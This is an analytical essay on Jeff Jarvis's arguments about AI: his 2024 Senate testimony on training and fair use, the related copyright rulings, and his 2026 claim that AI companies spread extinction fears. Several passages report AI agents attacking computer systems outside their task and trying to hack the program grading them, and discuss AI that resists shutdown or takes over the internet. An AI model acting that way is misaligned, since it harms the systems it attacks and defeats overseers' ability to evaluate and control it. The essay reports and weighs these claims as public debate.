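If a model makes one error in every ten thousand pieces of text, its chance of writing 100,000 pieces without an error is about 1 in 22,000. By this formula, it would have almost no chance of writing a correct proof of 17 million lines. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and a model can test its work, find mistakes and try again. Their case for specialised systems has held up better. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did so well because it was built for one task. They also point out that seemingly general models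 may specialise internally. But Claude, a general-purpose model, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

None of this shows that AI will kill anyone. AI would cause extinction only if people built systems that outdo them at whatever gives power over the world, failed to control what those systems aim at, and then couldn't stop them. The progress since 2023 makes the first condition much easier to believe, so anyone who dismissed extinction because they thought AGI was bullshit now needs another reason. But the proof is no evidence of what Claude would do with power, and METR's time horizons don't measure whether a model would resist being interrupted.

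In the same post about LeCun, Jarvis argues that intelligent machines "are still machines with plugs to pull". He assumes the point in dispute, because the doomers' fear, as Brennan explains it, is of a system that does not want people to turn it off and is capable enough to stop them. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his support for open models. Once thousands of people have copied a model onto their own computers, nobody has the authority to shut down every copy.

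## The 2024 Senate testimony and the dispute over fair use

Jarvis's claim that AI systems should be free to learn from published work does not depend on his views on AGI. He argued for it most fully on 10 January 2024, before the US Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Two weeks earlier, The New York Times had sued OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, for training models on millions of its articles without permission.

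The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists four witnesses: Jarvis; Roger Lynch, who ran the magazine publisher Condé Nast; Danielle Coffey, who ran the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for more than 2,200 publications; and Curtis LeGeyt, who ran the National Association of Broadcasters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. At this hearing, however, three of the four witnesses spoke for media companies.

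Jarvis was the only witness who defended training without payment, though others also opposed making payment mandatory, as The Decoder's *Journalism professor Jeff Jarvis says we need to "rethink copyright"* clarified in a correction. Coffey and LeGeyt thought their members already had sufficient rights, and they wanted AI companies to buy licences in the market. Lynch wanted Congress to state that companies must pay.

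### The testimony

Jarvis began with history from *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*. The Times had written in its complaint that strong copyright had protected people who gather news "since our nation's founding". In his written testimony, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Jarvis pointed out that the Copyright Act of 1790 covered only charts, maps and books, and that newspapers were not added to the statute until 1909. In the Post Office Act of 1792, Congress let newspapers mail one another copies for free. "Scissors editors" cut out and reprinted the articles, as Congress intended, because it wanted a national network of news.

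He then turned to radio. After newspaper publishers threatened to stop printing programme listings, broadcasters accepted the Biltmore Agreement of 1933, which limited them to two news updates a day, without advertising, and required them to buy the news from the newspapers' own wire services. Commentators had to wait twelve hours before discussing an event. Publishers also warned that radio endangered democracy, and Jarvis saw the same "sacred rhetoric" in the Times's lawsuit.

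The history corrects the Times, and the radio episode fits Jarvis's account of moral panic well, but this history is less informative about AI. Congress has since extended copyright to newspapers, so the 1790 Act does not determine what the present statute allows. The postal exchange was also reciprocal, since rival editors could clip each other's stories, whereas an AI company that copies a newspaper sends nothing back. The Biltmore Agreement restricted the reporting of facts, which copyright does not protect, while publishers now object mainly to the copying of whole articles.

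Jarvis said the "real question" was whether AI should have the same rights as journalists and everyone else to read, learn and use what they know. He warned that it is irresponsible to use LLMs where facts matter, citing CNET and other news companies that had published machine-written articles full of errors. But he also liked the idea of recording 100 school-board meetings and asking a model how many boards were discussing book bans, a task where facts also matter.

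Jarvis feared that publishers would restrict access to the open web. Common Crawl, a foundation that archives web pages and gives them to researchers for free, had collected 250 billion pages over sixteen years, and scholars had used them in 10,000 papers. Jarvis was "disturbed" that the Times wanted its articles erased from the archive. He was "delighted" that his own books were in Books3, a dataset that developers had used to train LLMs, because he writes to spread ideas as well as to make money. He asked what besides propaganda, spam and lies would be left in public to inform citizens and machines if reliable news moved behind paywalls.

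That worry is reasonable, but free copying could make the problem worse, because a publisher who earns nothing when a company trains on an open article has one more reason to restrict access to it.

Jarvis also opposed compulsory licences, an idea the US Copyright Office had raised. Under such a licence, a copyright owner receives a set payment for a use but cannot refuse it. He said that companies already offered a simple way to opt out through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants automated visitors to leave alone. Instead of stronger copyright, he suggested "creditright", an idea from discussions he had led for the World Economic Forum in 2012. People would have a right to credit for inspiring, remixing, performing or promoting a work, as well as for creating it. The reward might be money or just the credit. He called it "just one idea" and did not explain how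 anyone would trace a model's answer back to the people who had inspired it.

Later in the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Jarvis whether he wanted fair use to be broader or narrower. He said broader, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024).

Jarvis told the senators that he was offended to see publishers lobby for protection, "trading on the political capital earned through journalism". His own interests deserve scrutiny too. In 2017 CUNY announced the News Integrity Initiative, a $14 million project that Jarvis helped create, with Facebook among its founding funders. He wrote about the funding on his blog at the time and disclosed it in later posts about Facebook, where he said that no platform paid him personally. The biographical note in his Senate testimony mentions his post at CUNY but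 no money from technology companies. The grant came long before ChatGPT and does not make his view of copyright wrong, but it would have been better to tell the senators about it.

### The case for payment

In her statement for *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Coffey said that news revenue had fallen by 56 per cent since 2014, although traffic to the top 46 news sites had risen by 43 per cent. She blamed the dominant platforms, which carry publishers' work and keep up to 70 per cent of the advertising payments. She expected AI to make this worse, because chatbots answer questions with summaries, excerpts and sometimes whole articles, which serve the same readers and purpose as the originals.

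In his statement for *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), LeGeyt gave the example of someone who asked a well-known AI system for the latest news in Parkersburg, West Virginia. The system produced stories almost word for word from the website of WTAP, a local television station that had not given permission or been paid.

Lynch replied that opting out through robots.txt came too late for models that companies had already trained, and that publishers could not give up the search engines that sent them readers. He also warned that many media companies could go out of business before the lawsuits ended (Tobitt, 2024, *While New York Times litigates over AI, many media companies will liquidate*).

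The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, agreed with the publishers, calling payment "morally right" and "legally required". The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, also thought AI companies should compensate the media. Courtney Radsch, who directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, sent written testimony after the hearing. According to the institute's summary, *The Center for Journalism & Liberty at Open Markets Submits Written Testimony*, she argued that unpaid use deepens an existing inequality, since the platforms compete with publishers for advertising and also control the systems that sell it. She wanted rigorous enforcement of copyright.

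Coffey and Jarvis agreed more than the mood of the hearing suggested. Both asked Congress not to regulate licensing as a first resort, but they disagreed about whether a company needs a licence to train AI models.

Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, agreed with Jarvis on that question but not on everything else. In its letter to the subcommittee, *Oversight of AI* (2024), it expected courts to find that training is fair use and thought existing law could deal with any infringing output. It urged Congress not to write special copyright rules for news. But it warned that small outlets might become harder to find in search results if they used robots.txt to block AI companies. It proposed funding local journalism in other ways, such as tax credits for advertising and hiring, and a fee on large platforms. This seems a better way to divide the problem, because society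 may need to pay for more reporting even if training is lawful, and a win for the Times would not necessarily bring much money to a small paper in West Virginia.

### Canada's missing links

Jarvis cited Canada as evidence that payment laws backfire. Bill C-18 required Google and Facebook to negotiate with publishers over links to news. Google agreed to pay about $75 million, but Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the links. Jarvis testified that Facebook then lost no traffic, while publishers lost up to a third of theirs.

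He gave no source for either figure. The claim about Facebook has some support, since the analytics company Similarweb estimated in August 2023 that Canadians were using it about as much as before. The claim about publishers is harder to check. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found in 2024 that news outlets had lost about 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. But engagement means likes, comments and shares, not visits to a publisher's site, so the study neither confirms nor refutes "up to a third".

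The broader point that publishers benefit from links is sound. Even Lynch (2024), in *Questions for the Record*, told Hawley that visits from Facebook had been an important source of revenue for most digital publishers. But this weakens Jarvis's case on AI, because if links are what publishers get for letting platforms use their work, a chatbot that answers without sending anyone to the source takes that benefit away.

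### Fair use applied to one article

Fair use is the US copyright rule that allows some uses of protected work without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four statutory factors together to decide whether a use qualifies. Suppose a local paper publishes a 900-word article on why the council is closing a library. A company copies the article into its training data, and its chatbot later repeats most of it to a resident who asks about the closure.

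| Factor | Copying the article to train a model | Repeating the article in an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | The company analyses the text to build something new, which helps its case, but it does so for profit | The answer tells residents about the library, as the article did |
| Nature of the work | The article is published and factual, which helps the company, though the reporter's wording has protection | The answer repeats that wording |
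| Amount used | All 900 words, though no reader sees them | Most of the 900 words, in front of a reader |
| Effect on the market | No resident skips the article because of the training, but the paper may lose a licence fee | The resident has little reason to visit the paper |

A company could therefore defeat a claim over training but lose one over its chatbot's answer. In an intermediate case, the chatbot explains the closure accurately in its own words. Copyright does not protect facts, so the newspaper may have no claim, although it still loses the reader. The law already gives people and companies the right Jarvis asked for, to use information, and much of what publishers fear results from that right.

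A chatbot can repeat an article either because the model memorised passages in training or because the system fetches the page when a user asks (retrieval-augmented generation). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, applied this distinction to ChatGPT in October 2026. The foundation thinks the training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

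Word-for-word copying seems to be rare. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 instances in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, though OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. It also excludes close paraphrases, which can replace an article just as well.

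### Is a model a reader?

With his "right to learn", Jarvis invites senators to think of a model as a person reading a newspaper. But a person who reads an article makes no copy that the law recognises, while a company has to copy the article onto its own computers before training starts, and copyright law regulates copying. A person's right to learn also does not include taking a book from a shop without paying. A reader who has learned from a thousand reporters can write only a few stories a week, while a company can sell its model's writing to millions of customers at once.

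Lynch exaggerated the difference between a model and a human reader when he told the subcommittee that models keep complete copies of what they learn from. Models memorise some passages, but training mostly produces numerical patterns. The comparison with a reader supports the limited conclusion that picking up facts and style is not theft, since copyright protects neither. It does not excuse how a company obtained the text or how it later uses the model.

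In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether training AI is comparable to teaching people to write. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup likened the authors' complaint to a complaint that schools teach children to write well, which would also lead to more competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Chhabria's argument is stronger, because the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect on the market, and the number of competing works changes that effect.

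The US Copyright Office had also rejected the comparison in a report that May. It noted that people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, while developers work from perfect copies, and that a person who copies a whole book to learn from it does not automatically have a fair-use defence either.

### The law by late 2026

The Copyright Office expected some training to qualify as fair use, but not the commercial use of vast quantities of work to make competing content, especially when a company gets the work illegally. This is a much narrower right to learn than Jarvis wanted. The Office was closer to his position on compulsory licences. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

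In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted most of Jarvis's position on training, finding that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use. But he also ruled that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites to build a library. Anthropic settled. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), it will pay about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. A lawyer for the authors called this the largest known copyright recovery in history. Jarvis had been delighted that Books3 used his books, but it too was a collection of pirated copies. He can welcome the use of his own books, but he cannot consent for the other authors in the collection.

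Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* because the thirteen authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a flood of machine-written work could reduce sales of the originals. The decision supports Jarvis in its result but rejects his general principle.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* went further against Jarvis. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw service. Contractors turned thousands of headnotes into practice questions, and Ross trained its system to match the questions with passages from court opinions. Customers saw only the opinions, which are not under copyright. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves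 wrote in the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (2026), that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

The ruling matters for Jarvis because Ross lost even though its product never displayed a headnote. A company can therefore infringe by copying in order to learn. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first such decision by a US appeals court, but stresses that Ross's system did not generate new text. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it should concern companies defending generative AI, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit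 affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. The ruling does not bind the New York court hearing the Times's case. A chatbot maker can also argue that it is not trying to replace one particular database, although this defence is weaker when the chatbot answers questions about the news.

The Times and other news publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November 2026. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports their argument that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that training and retrieval both serve the original purpose of delivering news. They add that the companies' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise. If so, Jarvis has less reason to fear models that learn only from junk, though a model that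 can generalise may still lack recent local news.

Because of *Bartz*, how OpenAI obtained the articles may also matter. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported on newly unsealed material that could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls. It says it used Common Crawl's data, which was subject to the foundation's own robots.txt policy, and filtered out the publishers' sites.

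AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes a filing in which the Justice Department said the Times's reading of the law would create "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies" and keep competitors out. Jarvis had made a similar argument about protectionism to the Senate. A spokesman for the Times replied that the government was siding with "trillion-dollar AI companies". Letting developers train on copyrighted work without paying would help the small developers Jarvis worries about, but it would also help the largest companies.

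Jarvis has put more weight on what AI companies owe their sources. In the abstract of a September 2026 conference talk, he still wants to rethink copyright and still asks what moral responsibility journalists, authors and academics have to inform the public ("who wants stupid AI?"). But he also calls for fair systems for "crediting—and, yes, supporting—sources". He compares page numbers and title pages, which gave information a standard address, with AI training, which breaks text into numbers and loses the address. This loss is the practical obstacle to creditright, and he accepts that AI cannot recover the standards of print. The obstacle is smaller when a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question, because the system can identify the page it used and could link to the publisher or pay it.

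## The 2026 charge that AI companies spread doom and the press repeats it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that the post had 104 million views and that The Wall Street Journal covered it within hours.

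Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk.

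Many people in the industry were already worried. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. An incident at OpenAI followed, involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and he called on companies to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed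 a slower pace within nine hours.

### "They're Covering the Wrong AI Story"

Jarvis responded on 15 September with an article on Medium, which the education writer Stephen Downes summarised and quoted the same day in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* (Downes, 2026). By Downes's account, Jarvis argues that the press covers the dangers of AI when it should cover the beliefs of the people who run AI companies. These beliefs are the TESCREAL philosophies he had attacked since 2023, and he stresses that the "überwealthy zealots" who hold them have the money, celebrity and access to power to act on them. He complains that reporters "lap up" the companies' claims and treat their self-serving heads as experts and even intellectuals, although many left college early. Downes found the article "overstated and even crude", and too long, but "not wrong".

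The point about resources is good, because a strange philosophy matters more when its believers can spend billions on it. Reporters should find out what Altman and Amodei believe and whom they fund. The point about college is weak. Altman did drop out of Stanford, but Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both have doctorates, and whether someone has a degree has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

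The exposé of Altman's philosophy that Jarvis wants would also leave out what readers most needed to know that month: whether OpenAI's agents attacked systems against their instructions, why they did it, and whether the next version could do worse. To find out, a reporter has to ask the investigators, as well as engineers who don't work for an AI company.

### Who counts as a doomer

Jarvis went further in his glossary of 9 November, which contrasts what "we" mean by certain words with what "AI cultists" mean. A Politico headline had provoked him by reporting that the "AI doomers" who opposed AI companies in the midterm elections had won. The line beneath it credited the win to "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates". Jarvis accepted the second description but rejected the first, because he considers the doomers "the bad guys". He defines them as the AI builders who say that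 their own technology could destroy humankind and that they should therefore have "unfettered control over it".

Jarvis is right that a parent who wants chatbots kept away from children is not a doomer in the usual sense. But some safety hawks do fear extinction, and his new definition leaves no word for people who fear it and oppose the companies. It also leaves out Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the glossary calls doomerism's "primary prophet", because he wants AI development stopped and doesn't ask for control over it.

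Amodei fits Jarvis's definition of doomerism better than most, but he uses the word against other people. In January 2026 he urged readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way (Amodei, 2026).

Jarvis thinks the builders use familiar words in unfamiliar senses to confuse the public. The entry on "doom" doesn't support this. He gives the public's meaning as "'Bye, all" and the cultists' meaning as machines so powerful and uncontrollable that they can destroy humankind. He illustrates the latter with Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns every resource on Earth into paperclips. Both meanings describe the same outcome, and the second adds a cause. The two sides disagree about how likely that outcome is.

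He has a much better case on "safety". The compulsory safety tests Amodei proposes cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. In discussing which subjects Congress might take away from the states, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who fears extinction, places child safety among the "ordinary regulatory questions" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A voter who supported a candidate out of concern about teenagers using chatbots could therefore get an "AI safety" law that does nothing about the problem. The confusion need not be deliberate, since specialists often narrow the meaning of a common word, but a reporter should ask which kind of safety a bill covers.

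Jarvis puts "regulation" on the same list. If builders want unfettered control, as he says, then what they call regulation must leave them in charge, while the public means rules that restrain them. Readers can check this claim against the companies' public proposals.

In the glossary, Jarvis also offers evidence about Amodei's character, quoting a New York Times profile on a blog post Amodei wrote for the charity evaluator GiveWell about how to give away $10,000. Choosing between a tuberculosis charity and one that helped to vaccinate children, Amodei judged an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Jarvis calls this the bridge from utilitarianism to eugenics. But anyone who divides a limited sum between two health charities has to compare the deaths they prevent, at least implicitly. People can reasonably dislike Amodei's weights, but the weights have nothing to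 do with deciding who should be born. Amodei, a supposed longtermist, was also worrying in the post about tuberculosis, a present-day problem.

### From panic to credulity

In 2024 Jarvis mostly accused the press of raising a moral panic about technology that threatened its position, but now he mostly accuses it of believing the technology's owners. A newspaper can do both, but his theory of resentful incumbents explains only the first accusation, because a publisher who resents OpenAI has little reason to flatter its chief executive.

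He has also changed his attitude to public alarm. In *The Web We Weave* he treated alarm about children and the internet as part of a moral panic. In the glossary he places child-safety advocates who organise against AI companies on the public's side. Jarvis could fairly reply that the internet gives ordinary people a voice while an AI company concentrates power, but he would still need to explain why the advocates' evidence of harm is better this time.

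The charge that warnings of doom benefit AI companies predates 2026. Techdirt had already called Altman's warnings "AI panic marketing", listing remarks such as his fear of "lights out for all of us". In a May 2024 blog post, Jarvis paraphrased the developers' message as an invitation to invest in them and "let me write the laws that will govern what I do".

Jarvis never opposed all regulation, since his book allowed for rules on transparency and redress. In 2024 he resisted holding developers responsible for everything anyone might do with a model. He thought this would favour companies rich enough to buy insurance, and that responsibility generally lay with the user. His 2026 complaint about "unfettered control" implies that somebody ought to restrain those who build AI, but it doesn't commit him to any particular law.

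Amodei now asks for more corporate liability than Jarvis did. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he says companies should answer for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying a new AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. The two positions are compatible, because holding a company liable for its negligence does not mean blaming it for everything its users do. But it is awkward for Jarvis that Amodei, who is accused of seeking unfettered control, puts more of the burden on companies than Jarvis did.

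### What Amodei asked for

Amodei set out his proposals for legislation on 30 November, three weeks after the glossary, and Stanton (2026) lists them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. OpenAI's leaders also said that developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

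The table sets out the five principles and how each might affect Anthropic's position.

| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Small cost to a rich company, larger for a new rival |
| Outside testing | Government agencies or testers they license examine models, and the government can block a release or a training run | Heavy cost if the government blocks an Anthropic model |
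| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have | Little new cost, since Anthropic has already begun this |
| Speed limit | Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Lost time, though rivals lose it too |
| Pacing | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Possible protection for a company that is ahead |

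"Unfettered control" is a wrong description of these proposals, because they would let a government stop Anthropic from training a model. Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Jarvis could not have read the proposals when he wrote the glossary, but even the September essay called on governments to require other companies to accept embedded evaluators.

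Sacks accuses the companies of wanting restraints that suit them, which is harder to dismiss than Jarvis's charge that they want none. If compulsory testing cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a challenger with $100 million would spend half. Most start-ups would escape the rules, which would cover only frontier models, but one trying to catch up with Anthropic would not. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests that the companies may want to "block new competitors".

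Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, made the most careful version of the case in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei wanted the government to impose practices Anthropic already followed. Karpf concludes that all the proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

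Karpf was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argued that they would work beside Anthropic's staff with the same skills and data, perhaps for a fifth of the pay, and that many would apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers paid them properly instead, they would depend on those backers. He compared the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, and argued that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

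The November plan addresses part of this by making outside testing compulsory and giving the government the final decision. It doesn't solve the problem of pay, and a government that relies on testers who hope to work for Anthropic may never learn that it should block something. Congress could fund the evaluators and restrict the jobs they may take afterwards. The risk of capture is a weak reason to have no law, though it is a good reason to keep Anthropic from drafting it.

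AI companies' warnings seem to have irritated people in Washington, but investors were less put off. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". In September, President Trump and Congress had been in no hurry to act on the calls for regulation, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The sale doesn't show whether investors took the warnings as proof of a powerful product, as Jarvis would expect, or ignored them and looked at the revenue.

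Anthropic has also given up some time. It postponed training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later ones. These delays are real disadvantages in a race, though perhaps not large ones. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

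### Whether the warning makes sense from a builder

Jarvis calls it paradoxical and illogical to build something that you think could kill everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies and authoritarian states will build powerful AI anyway, so a careful company can reduce the danger by showing that safer methods work and pushing rivals to copy them. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the field.

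That argument is coherent, but it succeeds only if Anthropic's example reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the extra competition raises it, and nobody has measured either effect. Suppose the risk would be 10 per cent without Anthropic. If its example removes two percentage points, the world is safer with Anthropic in it if the competition adds one point, but more dangerous if it adds three. Anthropic has an enormous financial interest in concluding that it makes the world safer, and Jarvis is entitled to distrust its estimate.

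The people who most fear extinction from AI are often the AI companies' harshest critics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies spread the fear for their own benefit. Mowshowitz, replying to Amodei, calls Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good practice can make the risks very small.

Yudkowsky is the clearest case, because even by Jarvis's hostile account he is asking for the end of the companies' business. In the glossary, Jarvis writes that Yudkowsky wants all AI stopped until people are ready for it, and otherwise destroyed "with thermonuclear weapons", and adds, "This he calls safety." Jarvis also attributes Bostrom's loss of his post and his Oxford institute to the exposure of racist emails from his past, but why he lost them has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

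Coxon's resignation also fits the charge badly. A company that wanted to advertise its power would be unlikely to choose a departing employee who called it reckless, or a senior scientist who agreed that it had no plan. The resignation makes it much less likely that Coxon was selling the product, though it doesn't prove him right, since someone who resigns may still profit from attention or from shares he already owns.

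Two days after the resignation, Karpf (2026) accepted in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that "this isn't just marketing hype", because the people giving the warnings believe them, but he added that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. He pointed out that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the rationalist community. If a thousand people learned to fear AI from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgements. This argument is better than Jarvis's because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. But it doesn't cover evidence such as the incident at OpenAI, which outsiders can examine without trusting any rationalist.

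### The quarrel over the coverage

Karl Bode, a technology journalist, argues much as Jarvis does. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, attacked the press for building a week of hysteria on a man who had worked at Anthropic for four months. That figure omits most of Coxon's three years in the field. Ten days later Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, gave four purposes that doomsday talk serves:

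- It exaggerates what the companies' software can do.
- It prepares the way for protectionist laws.
- It separates executives from their own bad decisions.
- It distracts the public from other harms, including the collapse of effective regulators.

Bode is more specific than Jarvis about what reporters should cover instead. He wants stories about companies that use automated systems to deny people health care, about workers, and about an administration that dismissed its cybersecurity staff. These are good subjects, and readers can check the facts.

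Bode's account of the warning is much less accurate. He repeatedly says there is no evidence that software is about to become sentient or gain "human-level awareness". But Coxon warned about the abilities of a "self-improving superintelligence", and a machine can do harm without having feelings. Bode also says the hacking software did what its makers had programmed it to do, whereas Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. This factual disagreement matters far more than Coxon's age or his opinion of Trump. Bode grants that criminals might use AI agents to make bioweapons or disable a power grid, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast.

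Jarvis and Bode have good evidence that some journalists were credulous. On 2 December Axios ran *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" In it, VandeHei and Allen (2026) told readers that the companies were begging for someone to slow or stop them. But Amodei had just written that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted to keep building AI under rules.

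But the press was divided. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the ten days after Coxon's post "absurd and irresponsible". In Prospect, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the extinction story, which is close to Jarvis's thesis. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained in the Irish Times that the coverage left readers short of answers. The same complaint applies to many of the sceptics, who often focused on the motives of the people giving the warnings.

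The people who fear extinction have mostly answered AI sceptics in general rather than Jarvis by name. In November Bregman (2026) wrote in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that the experts who had sounded reasonable for ten years had repeatedly underestimated AI, while those who had sounded insane had been right. He used to believe the first group and now listens to the second. The second group's record is evidence against Bode's claim that the companies exaggerate what AI can do. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about what it will do. The argument applies only partly to Jarvis, who dismisses AGI but has never thought AI useless.

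Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a position that Jarvis could adopt without his theory of motives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI could transform society as electricity did without being anything like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI affects society, and they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

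Kapoor and his colleagues call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its network fails is safer whether a criminal or a runaway AI agent caused the failure, and its managers can buy a backup system without knowing whether Amodei is sincere. Yudkowsky would answer that no backup helps against a machine that can outwit everyone defending against it. Kapoor and his colleagues doubt that present progress is likely to produce such a machine, and evidence about AI could in principle settle that disagreement.
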